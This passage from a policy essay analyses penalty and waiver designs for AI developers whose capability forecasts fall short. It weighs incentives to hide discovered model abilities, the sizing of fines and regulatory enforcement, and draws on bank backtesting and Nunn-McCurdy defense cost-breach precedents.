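The honest developer could be charged more than the table suggests. If a new technique adds 16 points to one run in ten, the developer's average charge before waivers rises from $6.6 million to about $15 million. The regulator therefore needs something like the Basel exception for sudden changes in markets. If several developers and the outside forecasters all missed by a similar amount for the same reason, the regulator should waive the charges and require everyone to update their methods.

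### Hidden abilities

Any penalty for misses gives a developer a reason to search less thoroughly for new abilities after training, or to keep quiet about those it finds. Banks have also been able to influence their own test results. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that many banks tested their loss forecasts against profits that included fees and income from trades made during the day, which the forecasts weren't meant to cover. Including this income can make a bad model pass and lower the capital the bank must hold. Managers of the Marine Corps' AH-1Z helicopter program reportedly avoided a critical cost breach by cutting their planned purchase from 105 aircraft to 58.

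Independent testing is the main answer, because it keeps developers from scoring themselves. But outside testers may still miss an ability that the developer's staff find months later, so the law also has to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose a developer owes $30 million for a miss, plus another $150 million if it is caught hiding it. Hiding the miss then saves money on average only if the chance of discovery is below 17%. Halving the charge for developers that report promptly would lower that figure to 8%, but if every developer reported, it would also halve the average charge for shading. The waiver is a better incentive for honest developers, because they can report a miss and usually pay nothing.

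### Fines that are too small or too large

A $30 million charge can deter a developer from shading its forecast even if its model earns $100 million a month, enough to cover the charge in nine days. The charge has to outweigh what the developer gains by shading, which may be much less than the model is worth. But if early safeguards also delay the model by a month, an honest forecast would cost the developer $130 million, including the month's lost revenue, and the penalties would be far too low.

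The regulator could raise every charge fourfold, or it could keep the model out of use until the missing safeguards are in place, which costs the developer more when the model is more valuable. The second option works only if the regulator is willing to use it. The Nunn-McCurdy record suggests that officials will usually excuse a project they consider essential, and a government that sees AI as a contest with foreign rivals would be under the same pressure. Officials are more likely to impose a milder sanction, such as outside review of the next two forecasts.

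If the penalty for forecasting too low is heavy enough, every developer will declare a score near 100, and the regulator will not learn which models are dangerous. The Canadian banks' forecasts had lost some of their value because they were overstated, whatever the reason for the overstatement. Berkowitz and O'Brien likewise warn that overstated forecasts are less useful for measuring actual risk.

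Limiting the charges to developers that skipped safeguards reduces this danger, because a developer that has already bought safeguards gains nothing by declaring 95 instead of 72. That developer also has little financial reason to forecast carefully, so the regulator should still publish the developer's forecast errors. Below the trigger, an honest developer that expects 63 would switch to buying early safeguards only if its average charge exceeded about $24 million. Its average charge before waivers is $6.6 million, less than a third of that, so the legislature could raise the charges somewhat before honest developers start to overstate.

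### Evidence for choosing between designs

The case for waivers depends on whether reviewers can recognise a bad forecast from its file. A regulator could test this before any penalty took effect by collecting the files from completed training runs, removing the most alarming experiments from some copies, and asking reviewers who don't know how the runs turned out which forecasts they would excuse. If they excused most forecasts with complete files and few with altered ones, a fault-based schedule would be practical. If they couldn't tell the difference, waivers would protect dishonest developers as well as unlucky ones, and it would make more sense to charge small penalties regardless of fault and supervise developers more closely.

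The size of the charges depends on the full cost of early safeguards, including lost research time. Developers have a reason to exaggerate that cost, so auditors would need to compare security budgets and project schedules from runs with and without the safeguards.

If developers' forecasts rose well above outsiders' for the same runs after the law took effect, without a matching rise in test scores, that would suggest the charges were too heavy. Forecasts clustered just below the trigger would suggest the charges were too light. The regulator should also publish every waiver and the reason for it, so that legislators can see whether it excuses most large misses, as the Pentagon does.
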